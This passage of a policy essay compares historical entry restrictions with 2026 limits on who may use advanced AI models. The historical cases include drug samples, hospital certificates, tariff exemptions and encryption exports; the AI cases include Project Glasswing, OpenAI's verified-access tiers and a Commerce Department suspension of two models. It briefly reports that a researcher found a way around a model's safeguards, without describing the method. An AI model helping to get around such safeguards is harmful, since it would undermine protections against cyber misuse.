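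A generic company can't use the law to avoid the safety rules. If the drug has restricted distribution, the company first needs an authorisation from the FDA, which has 120 days to decide. The manufacturer then has 31 days to deliver, according to the law firm Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020). The FDA decides whether the buyer can handle the drug safely, and the manufacturer can no longer block a competitor by refusing to supply it. Congress also made it easier for a generic company to run a separate but comparable safety programme, so the original manufacturer can't delay the generic by refusing to agree on a shared one.

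Of the six cases, this is the most worrying precedent for access lists. The FDA had good safety reasons for the restriction, and nobody needed to bribe an official. The trouble came from letting the seller decide who could buy. AI developers that sell their own applications could likewise refuse access to rivals that need a restricted model. Those rivals would need continuing access, whereas a generic drug company needs only one purchase. The problem is probably smaller between rival developers, since a laboratory can train and release its own model without buying access to anyone else's.

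### Hospitals and the competitor's veto

In 35 American states and Washington, DC, a company must obtain a certificate of need to open or expand certain health facilities or buy some kinds of equipment. State officials judge whether the area needs the project, so they can reject even a safe and well-run hospital. New York began restricting hospital construction in 1964. A federal law signed in 1975 aimed to restrain costs by threatening to withhold money from states that did not adopt similar programmes.

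Congress repealed that law in 1986, but most states kept their programmes. By then, hospitals had less reason to overbuild because Medicare and private insurers had changed how they paid for treatment. Supporters now argue that the state laws keep struggling hospitals open, including those that treat many poor patients. That may be true, but it wasn't why Congress pressed the states to adopt them. These programmes are some of the best evidence that an entry restriction can survive for decades after its original purpose has weakened.

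Established hospitals can take part in the decision on a newcomer's application. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that all but six of the 38 states with such laws let others intervene in an application. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing. Critics call this power to intervene the competitor's veto, although officials still make the final decision. Even an unsuccessful objection delays the newcomer and adds to its expenses. One consulting firm in North Carolina put its fees at $27,000 or more for help with an application and a hearing, and as much as $300,000 for an appeal.

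Certificate-of-need laws do seem to reduce entry. Courtemanche and Garuccio review studies from several decades and conclude that in most cases the laws leave fewer competing facilities and more procedures per hospital. They find little evidence of higher prices or hospital profits, although economists would expect prices to rise. *After CON* quotes two who argued in 1993 that the laws push prices up by reducing supply. One plausible explanation is that established hospitals also need permission to expand, and they can't simply raise prices, because the government sets some of them and insurers negotiate others. Another is that prices and profits are hard to measure, so the effect might exist without showing up.

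The results on quality are mixed too. For procedures that only hospitals perform, such as heart surgery, most studies find that the laws have no effect or a harmful one. For operations that specialist clinics can also perform, such as orthopaedic surgery, most estimates favour the laws, perhaps because officials check whether a new clinic can get patients to a hospital in an emergency. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, so its milder conclusions may deserve some caution, though it reports the evidence on restricted entry plainly.

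*The Relationship Between Certificate of Need Laws and Mortality* (Cantor, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) compared county death rates in states that repealed their laws between 1979 and 2004 with those in states that didn't. Cancer deaths fell in the short run after repeal, mostly because fewer people died of lung cancer. Deaths from heart disease and from all causes didn't change. States that repeal a law differ from those that keep it in many other ways, so neither this study nor the wider literature settles whether these laws affect mortality.

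Established firms can therefore keep rivals out without becoming much richer. Banks and software companies on an AI access list might gain more than hospitals did, because they are freer to set their prices. The list also might not limit how much they could use the model, whereas certificate-of-need laws restrict established hospitals as well as new ones.

### Tariff exemptions and political donations

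In 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and let American companies apply for exemptions. The US Trade Representative, part of the executive branch, decided each application without effective outside oversight. Its three published criteria were whether the tariff would harm American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

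Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether politics also affected the decisions. They analysed 7,015 of the 52,747 applications, all from publicly traded companies with complete records. Officials approved 14.6% of these. The researchers collected each company's lobbying expenses and its political action committee's donations in the 2016 election cycle. They chose 2016 because companies couldn't yet have been donating to escape these tariffs. They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no decision, and controlled for company finances, industry, product type and the published criteria.

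| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying expenses | +2.15 percentage points |

The second row is the most important because it is hard to see how donating to the opposition could weaken a company's case for an exemption. Lobbying and friendly contact with the party in power, by contrast, might help a company by giving officials useful information. The result for donations held when the researchers excluded Republican-leaning states and industries that donate heavily to Republicans, and when they controlled for exposure to political risk. The result for lobbying was weaker and lost statistical significance in several of these tests.

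The strongest influence on decisions was one of the published criteria, rather than politics. Officials almost never exempted products that China had marked as strategic. Fotak and colleagues estimate that donations and lobbying produced 94 additional approvals, out of about 1,024. This is a net figure, so it leaves out some of the companies that lost an exemption because they had supported Democrats. Each approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million, judging by share prices in the days around the decision. Share prices rose more for companies with weaker Republican connections, so investors apparently knew that these companies were less likely to get an exemption.

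Donations aren't random, and companies that give to Republicans may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study also covers only one administration, and Fotak and colleagues don't claim that others would behave the same way. That limitation matters less here because the same president signed Executive Order 14409. Officials may be even more tempted to favor donors with an access list, because a place on the list benefits only the company that gets it, whereas exempting a product from the China tariffs benefited every company that imported it.

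### Steel exemptions without the donations

The same administration ran a separate exemption programme for steel and aluminium through the Department of Commerce. An inspector general oversaw it, and the department posted applications and objections online. Fotak and colleagues matched 14,671 of these applications to publicly traded companies and found no relationship between political spending and approval. The contrast suggests that oversight and openness can limit favouritism. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the department approved almost 89% of these applications, leaving companies much less to compete over. The inspector general also warned that some communications by department officials suggested improper influence.

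Established firms had a lot of influence in the steel programme because American steel producers could formally object to an application by telling the department that they were able to supply the product themselves. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), the department denied 82% of steel applications that drew an objection and 14% of the rest. Objections to steel applications came from 95 companies, and five of them filed about half.

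Part of that gap is legitimate, because the programme was supposed to refuse exemptions for steel that American companies could supply. But the department didn't verify producers' claims. It denied 222 steel and aluminium applications even though every objecting producer admitted that it would need longer than the department's usual limit of eight weeks to make the product. Objections also slowed decisions. The department missed its deadlines for 96% of the applications that drew objections, compared with 75% of the others.

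Officials had expected 4,500 applications and received more than 100,000. In December 2020 they exempted 108 steel and 15 aluminium product categories for all importers, as the Mercatus Center's *Troubling Relief* recounts, but the department expected this to reduce applications by only 5.6%. The same reform also helped domestic producers. Officials could now reject an application even if the domestic producer could not deliver within eight weeks, as long as it could deliver sooner than the foreign supplier. Case-by-case decisions had become a burden on the department as well as on applicants, but producers kept their right to object.

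### Encryption exports

In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Americans could buy it freely, but a company needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The National Security Agency advised on applications, and officials considered both the product and the foreign customer. Companies could get quick approval for mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. Netscape therefore produced a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

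Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, which was already too few to be secure in 1995, when a French researcher used computers at his workplace to break a message from Netscape's export version in eight days. Foreign users had weaker protection, and American software companies had to maintain two versions of their products while foreign competitors advertised stronger encryption. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

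The government also tried something close to an access list. From 1997, it let foreign customers of approved banks use 128-bit encryption for online banking. A bank needed a special certificate, which switched an ordinary export browser to the stronger keys when a customer visited the bank's site. Officials later extended the privilege to insurers, medical organisations and online merchants. Certificate companies kept selling the special certificates at a premium for years after the restriction ended.

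Several pressures ended the policy. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Large software companies lobbied for change, with support from many of their customers. Court challenges added to the pressure. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, finding that the licensing rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew that ruling, but the government changed the rules before the court decided. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

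The encryption controls didn't entrench much of an industry, partly because they hurt the largest American software companies. Customers and sellers with money and lawyers can overturn a restriction, as Stigler's work on occupational licensing would suggest. Foreign alternatives also helped overturn the controls. The technical damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

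The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because encryption controls divided Americans from foreigners and so didn't give one American bank an advantage over another. Excluded foreign users could also get equally good encryption elsewhere, since the mathematics was public. A company excluded from the best AI model may not be able to find an equally good one.

### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

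A government can screen customers by published conditions instead of choosing a favoured few. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, American laboratories have had to register before they keep certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture publish the list of agents and the conditions for keeping them. A laboratory must appoint a responsible official, write plans for safety, security and emergencies, and pass an inspection. The FBI must check the background of everyone with access, and the law lists the grounds for refusal, such as a serious criminal conviction.

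The number of registered laboratories is not capped. A new laboratory doesn't have to prove that the country needs it, and existing laboratories have no right to object. If officials refuse, suspend or revoke a registration, the laboratory has 30 days to appeal. Registrations last up to three years, so even established laboratories must show again that they meet the conditions.

These rules are still burdensome. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the rules took effect. The numbers of papers and new authors both increased after 2002, which suggests that the field was not closed to newcomers. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much. Government funding for biodefence also grew very quickly in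 those years, and some of that money would probably have been less productive even without the new rules.

Pathogen laboratories are few enough that inspectors can visit all of them. A popular AI model could have millions of business customers, and most would find a three-year registration and an FBI check absurd. Such requirements are more relevant to a model's most dangerous functions, which far fewer customers need.

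### Why some restrictions favoured established firms

The six cases come from very different industries, and nobody assigned the rules at random, so comparing them can't establish exactly how much each feature matters. The comparison is still informative, particularly because the tariff exemptions came in two versions.

| Restriction | Discretion of officials | Say for established firms | Applicant's remedy | Effect on established firms |
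|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Limited by tests of the drug | No veto | New evidence or appeal | Fewer new competitors, no exclusive access |
| Restricted drugs before 2019 | Small, since the seller decided | Could refuse samples | Slow antitrust lawsuits | Longer monopolies |
| Hospital certificates | Wide | Could object in most states | Hearing or appeal, often expensive | Fewer rivals, little sign of higher profits |
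| China tariff exemptions | Wide | None that was decisive | No formal appeal | Advantage for the president's supporters |
| Steel tariff exemptions | Moderate | Could object | Rebuttal or new application | Protection for domestic producers |
| Encryption exports | Wide | None | Mostly political pressure and lawsuits | Many large firms lost sales |
| Pathogen laboratories | Narrow | None | Appeal within 30 days | No obvious barrier to new researchers |

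Established firms were most successful at keeping competitors out where they had a say in the decision, as they did for restricted drugs, hospitals and steel. Only the drug manufacturers could block a competitor by themselves. Official discretion caused a different problem in the China tariff programme, where it rewarded political allies, who weren't necessarily the leading firms in their industries. The steel programme shows that removing one of these problems doesn't remove the other.

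Published criteria help only if they are specific and somebody checks the facts. The China programme had criteria, but "harm to American interests" can mean almost anything. Steel applicants faced much clearer questions, but the department accepted the producers' answers without verifying them. Pathogen laboratories can find out in advance what they need to do, and no competitor supplies the evidence against them.

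A right of appeal can also delay the newcomers it is supposed to protect. In Oklahoma, for example, a competitor can ask the state to reconsider a hospital project that officials have already approved. Under the CREATES Act, by contrast, only the excluded company can sue, the court has a definition of fair terms to apply, and it usually orders the product to be supplied.

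## Restricted releases chosen by the developers

In February 2019, OpenAI began restricting models over possible misuse. Its GPT-2 model wrote passable paragraphs of English, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months, and let a few research groups study the largest version early. The delay gave little protection, because two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full-sized version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Machine-written spam did become common a few years later, but people produced it with much better models that were sold to the public.

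### Project Glasswing

In 2026, a developer could point to more concrete dangers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it had used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of serious flaws that software makers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon and wanted the owners of important software to fix their flaws first. It said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

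Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It advertised an application route only for maintainers of open-source software.

Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, which let them keep most of the benefit of early access at first. After the preview, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

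In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion suits a defensive programme, but it also favours large suppliers. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but about 200 organisations had them.

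Most customers didn't wait long for a similar model. On 2 June, Anthropic said it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that passes some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager conceded that these safeguards would also divert some legitimate security work.

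The exclusive window therefore lasted about nine weeks for most uses, although a government order soon interrupted access to the new models. Security teams waited longer. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. In October, six months after the first partners got access, Anthropic opened a three-tier programme in which security teams could apply to use Mythos models directly.

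### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's repairs are the best evidence that a head start can protect people who aren't on the list. However, Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

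Records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures below come from The Decoder. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which also counts flaws found with other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have been repaired | 97 | 629 |
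| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Checking and repairing flaws is the slowest part of the work. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product for scanning code, business customers used it with a model already on general sale to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that a repair team is often more useful than exclusive access to the best model.

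Independent researchers have also questioned Anthropic's numbers. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. In Anthropic's earlier checks, reviewers had likewise confirmed the severity of only 62% of the flaws that Claude rated high or critical. The number of serious open-source flaws is therefore probably well below the figure in the first headlines, though still large.

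In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details. He was right that outsiders couldn't check most of the findings. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but offered no data. Anthropic cites several outside tests in which Mythos did better, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute, where it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

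It is harder to tell whether the repairs prevented any attacks. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, in another analysis, identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws disclosed in that period. The predicted surge in attacks therefore hadn't happened by midsummer. The analysis can't show whether this was because defenders had repaired the worst flaws in time or because few attackers had comparable tools, and it covers less than three months of Glasswing.

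### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI relied more on applications than invitations. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels of access for people who gave more proof that they were cybersecurity defenders. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work that resembles an attack.

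In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a specialised model for a limited group. The full version followed in June and, according to OpenAI, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is small, so for many users the main benefit was probably fewer refusals rather than greater ability.

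The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two levels of access, Blue and Red. Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Red is for advanced work, such as simulated attacks on a company's own systems. Individual users have needed a hardware security key since September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (2026).

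OpenAI used these levels to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had delayed the model after safety tests revealed hacking abilities that it classed as critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to admit paying ChatGPT users within days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The table follows the current rules on OpenAI's help page.

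| Level | Who can get it | Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Standard | None |
| Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Standard, unless the user's organisation has Red | None |
| Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with further approval | Businesses that also pass a security check | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber |

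Users don't have to join Daybreak to write, program or do research with Astra, so the exclusion is much narrower than in the GPT-5.6 preview. But independent researchers, who find many security flaws, can't apply for Red. They can get fewer refusals on some weaker models, though usually not on Astra.

OpenAI considers applicants' identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicants' ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Applicants can learn more from these criteria than from a secret list, but much less than from the rules for pathogen laboratories. A large company can show that it strengthens cybersecurity broadly more easily than a small one can. OpenAI's help page gives no deadline for a decision and describes no way to appeal.

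### Seller, regulator and competitor

Critics object that Anthropic and OpenAI were regulating a market in which they also sold products. Axios described the two companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, and reported that organisations had lobbied Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview. Rent-seeking theory predicts such lobbying when one decision-maker chooses case by case. Lobbying a supplier is probably cheaper than lobbying a government, though, and the reports don't show how much anyone spent.

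The conflict of interest is greater because developers also compete with some of the companies they screen. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% when news of Mythos leaked in March, because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for their products. The next month, Anthropic named two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as launch partners. It may well have chosen them because they protect so many customers, but they could start using a tool that smaller rivals couldn't buy.

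Developers also decide which security companies can build the restricted models into their own products. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak users to do this. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), companies in a separate partner programme can use the less restricted version of GPT-5.5 in products for their customers. Anthropic planned something similar in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the customer would receive only a result, such as a suggested repair, and couldn't ask the model to write an attack. This is a good way to protect people who can't get direct access, but it could make a security company's sales depend on a supplier that sells a rival product.

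Developers can reasonably defend choosing who got access. They knew their models best, and in April no public body was ready to screen customers. Unrestricted sales would have let attackers buy the models too. CyberScoop noted that a joint report by three security organisations warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Since July, the government's disputed role in approving partners has extended to both companies' lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

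The need for a head start justifies early access for Mozilla or the Linux Foundation better than for a bank. One partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. That was useful, but banks without early access face the same kind of fraud.

The evidence on entrenchment is mixed. Glasswing's members received Mythos Preview, then an upgrade to Mythos 5, and in October they moved straight into the new programme's Specialized Access tier. Repeated admission of the same organisations is one of the warning signs of entrenchment. But the list grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and other security teams can now apply. Nobody seems to have compared the market shares of admitted and excluded security companies.

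### Computing capacity, copying and publicity

Developers had other possible reasons to limit access. In *Cut Off* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in May that access to the best AI would soon be scarce and selective for everyone outside a small group of American companies. He expected three pressures to reinforce each other, and he did not blame Anthropic.

The first is security, which includes preventing copying as well as misuse. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the leaders, such as China's DeepSeek, depended partly on this method. If a rival can copy a model within six months, the original developer has little time to recover the cost of research, and so has a commercial reason to check customers more strictly.

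The second pressure is limited computing capacity, since answering each request uses scarce chips. Leicht notes that Anthropic was so short of capacity that it had sought a deal to use its rival xAI's data centre. A developer in that position gains less from admitting a new customer, particularly a foreign one that brings legal and security costs.

Leicht expected American officials to use access to models as leverage in trade and other disputes once they had a formal role in releases. He predicted that security agencies would get a model first, then trusted defenders, then companies that passed strict checks. Most other people would use it only through products with limited functions. By the time they had full access, the next model would already be going through the same process.

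Leicht's proposals include more data centres, better security against the dangers that justify restrictions, and deals in which allied countries offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for guaranteed access. If a developer broke such a deal, its data centre would lose power.

He correctly forecast that Anthropic would offer Mythos to business customers through a product that returns only findings and repairs. But Fable 5 and Astra reached the general public sooner than his sequence suggests, without most of their cyber functions. He also argued that a successor to Mythos would cost more than Mythos itself. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The new model is more capable than the original, and its price is about a third as high. Price isn't the same as cost, and a newer model may use more tokens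 for each task. Still, a severe shortage of computing capacity should have pushed the price up.

The fear of copying doesn't explain the present restrictions well either. Fable 5.2, which the public can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, so a competitor could try to copy most of Mythos 5.2's abilities from it. Limited capacity and the fear of copying may have been better reasons for the original restriction in April, when no public version existed.

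Publicity is the hardest motive to rule out, because restricting a model suggests that it is powerful and makes its developer's claims harder to check. Both companies were also considering selling shares to the public. But Anthropic gave up revenue and paid for much of the partners' use, and Mozilla's repairs were useful regardless of Anthropic's motives.

### Use inside the companies

Developers are the first to have exclusive access to their models. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before it announced Project Glasswing. Its employees could have used the model for any work, including research on its successor, while most partners were supposed to use it only to find and fix flaws.

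In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and had not published the same measurement for other developers. Even if the estimate is roughly right, it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic is making progress, because people may still have to check the results or wait for experiments to finish.

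A customer list can't remove this advantage, and neither can a safety review that begins when the model is ready for release. In the worked example with invented numbers, an advantage kept growing only when access never opened. Customers are close to that situation, because by the time a model goes on general sale, its developer may already be using a better one. The leading developers are not in that situation relative to each other, since OpenAI and Google have unreleased models too. Internal use therefore probably widens the gap between the leading developers and everyone else more than it widens the gaps among them.

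## Restrictions directed by the US government in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in those decisions. His administration then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but officials kept some of their new influence.

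### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Section 3(b) of the order, published in the Federal Register, combines the 30-day review and the list of trusted partners in one voluntary framework. This gives officials a say in both who gets a model early and whether it needs special treatment, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building is covered.

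A model is covered because of its hacking abilities, apparently however good its safeguards are. Section 3 sets no pass mark for the 30-day review, and it doesn't specify what officials should do with the results or what a developer must show before selling the model to everyone. As the section is written, the developer could ignore a bad result, and could also skip the list and release the model to the public as soon as the review ended.

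The order gives little guidance on which partners to choose. Under the order, their early access should "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. These aims are broad enough to cover almost any large software company as well as a power company.

In a separate provision, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller institutions, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If officials act on this, it could do more against entrenchment than adding more large companies to a list, because small hospitals and banks have old systems to protect and little money for lobbyists. It is unclear how many of these smaller institutions have received a covered model.

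In May, Trump rejected a draft order that would have given officials up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. The signed order's cut to 30 days shortened the review for everyone but didn't limit the exclusive window.

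Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing. An essay in Just Security says that Trump couldn't have created a licensing system by order without a law to support it, and he cited none. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3. The order's general provisions preserve agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

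### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

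Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to a warning from an Amazon researcher who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the warning on to officials. Amazon was one of Anthropic's launch partners and also builds its own models, so the case slightly resembles the steel producers' objections to their competitors' tariff exemptions. But Reddie doesn't suggest that Amazon asked for a suspension, and a company that finds a security problem should report it.

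In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the problem was serious. It argued that the method worked only in narrow circumstances and had revealed minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that if officials applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders couldn't easily check its account because Commerce's letter gave no technical details.

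Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had joined its own staff in attacking Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. One part of the US government had therefore helped test the model, and another withdrew it three days after it went on sale. Tests before release are much less useful to a developer if they don't lead to a decision that the whole government will respect.

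Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without first publishing a rule or hearing from other companies. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later.

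The letter's legal argument was unusual. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security.

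Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, the law may treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule could plausibly cover an Anthropic employee who can copy a model's trained parameters. It fits a customer less well, because the customer receives only the model's answers.

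Commerce's earlier decisions make its position harder to defend. In 2016 it wrote that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but that possibility alone doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release.

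The government's best reply is that a foreign company could use distillation to copy a model from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that distillation resembles reverse-engineering object code, which the rules allow.

Lawyers disagree about how weak the government's case is. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled product, but Commerce restricted the models rather than particular answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use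 of export law as unprecedented.

A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Future officials could then try the same argument, and developers would not know whether they could resist.

### From an export rule to a list of customers

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He listed them in an annex to a letter, and Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them or their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

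On 12 June, access legally depended only on whether a user was a foreign national. Two weeks later, an American company's access depended on whether Lutnick had named it, even if all its employees were American citizens. Anthropic's difficulty in checking nationality contributed to this change, since checking 100 employers is much easier than checking millions of passports.

About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). If Lutnick chose mostly from those firms, about half of them had to wait longer for Mythos 5. The firms that waited presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, because the directive covered only the two new models. The general public had no substitute, so for more than two weeks the gap in access between Glasswing's members and everyone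 else was wider than Anthropic had planned.

Commerce removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers around the world the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the model had been withdrawn 18 days earlier. In exchange for the removal, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised. Lutnick added that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. GovConWire reports that the company's own list of commitments includes giving the government access to models before release.

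Officials therefore used a dispute over two models to obtain promises about later ones. The influence they gained has already outlasted the restriction, which is one of the signs of entrenchment. However, the promises all concern security, and none of the published conditions helped the president politically or favoured another company. A government that wanted only safer models would probably have asked for much the same things.

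### The GPT-5.6 preview

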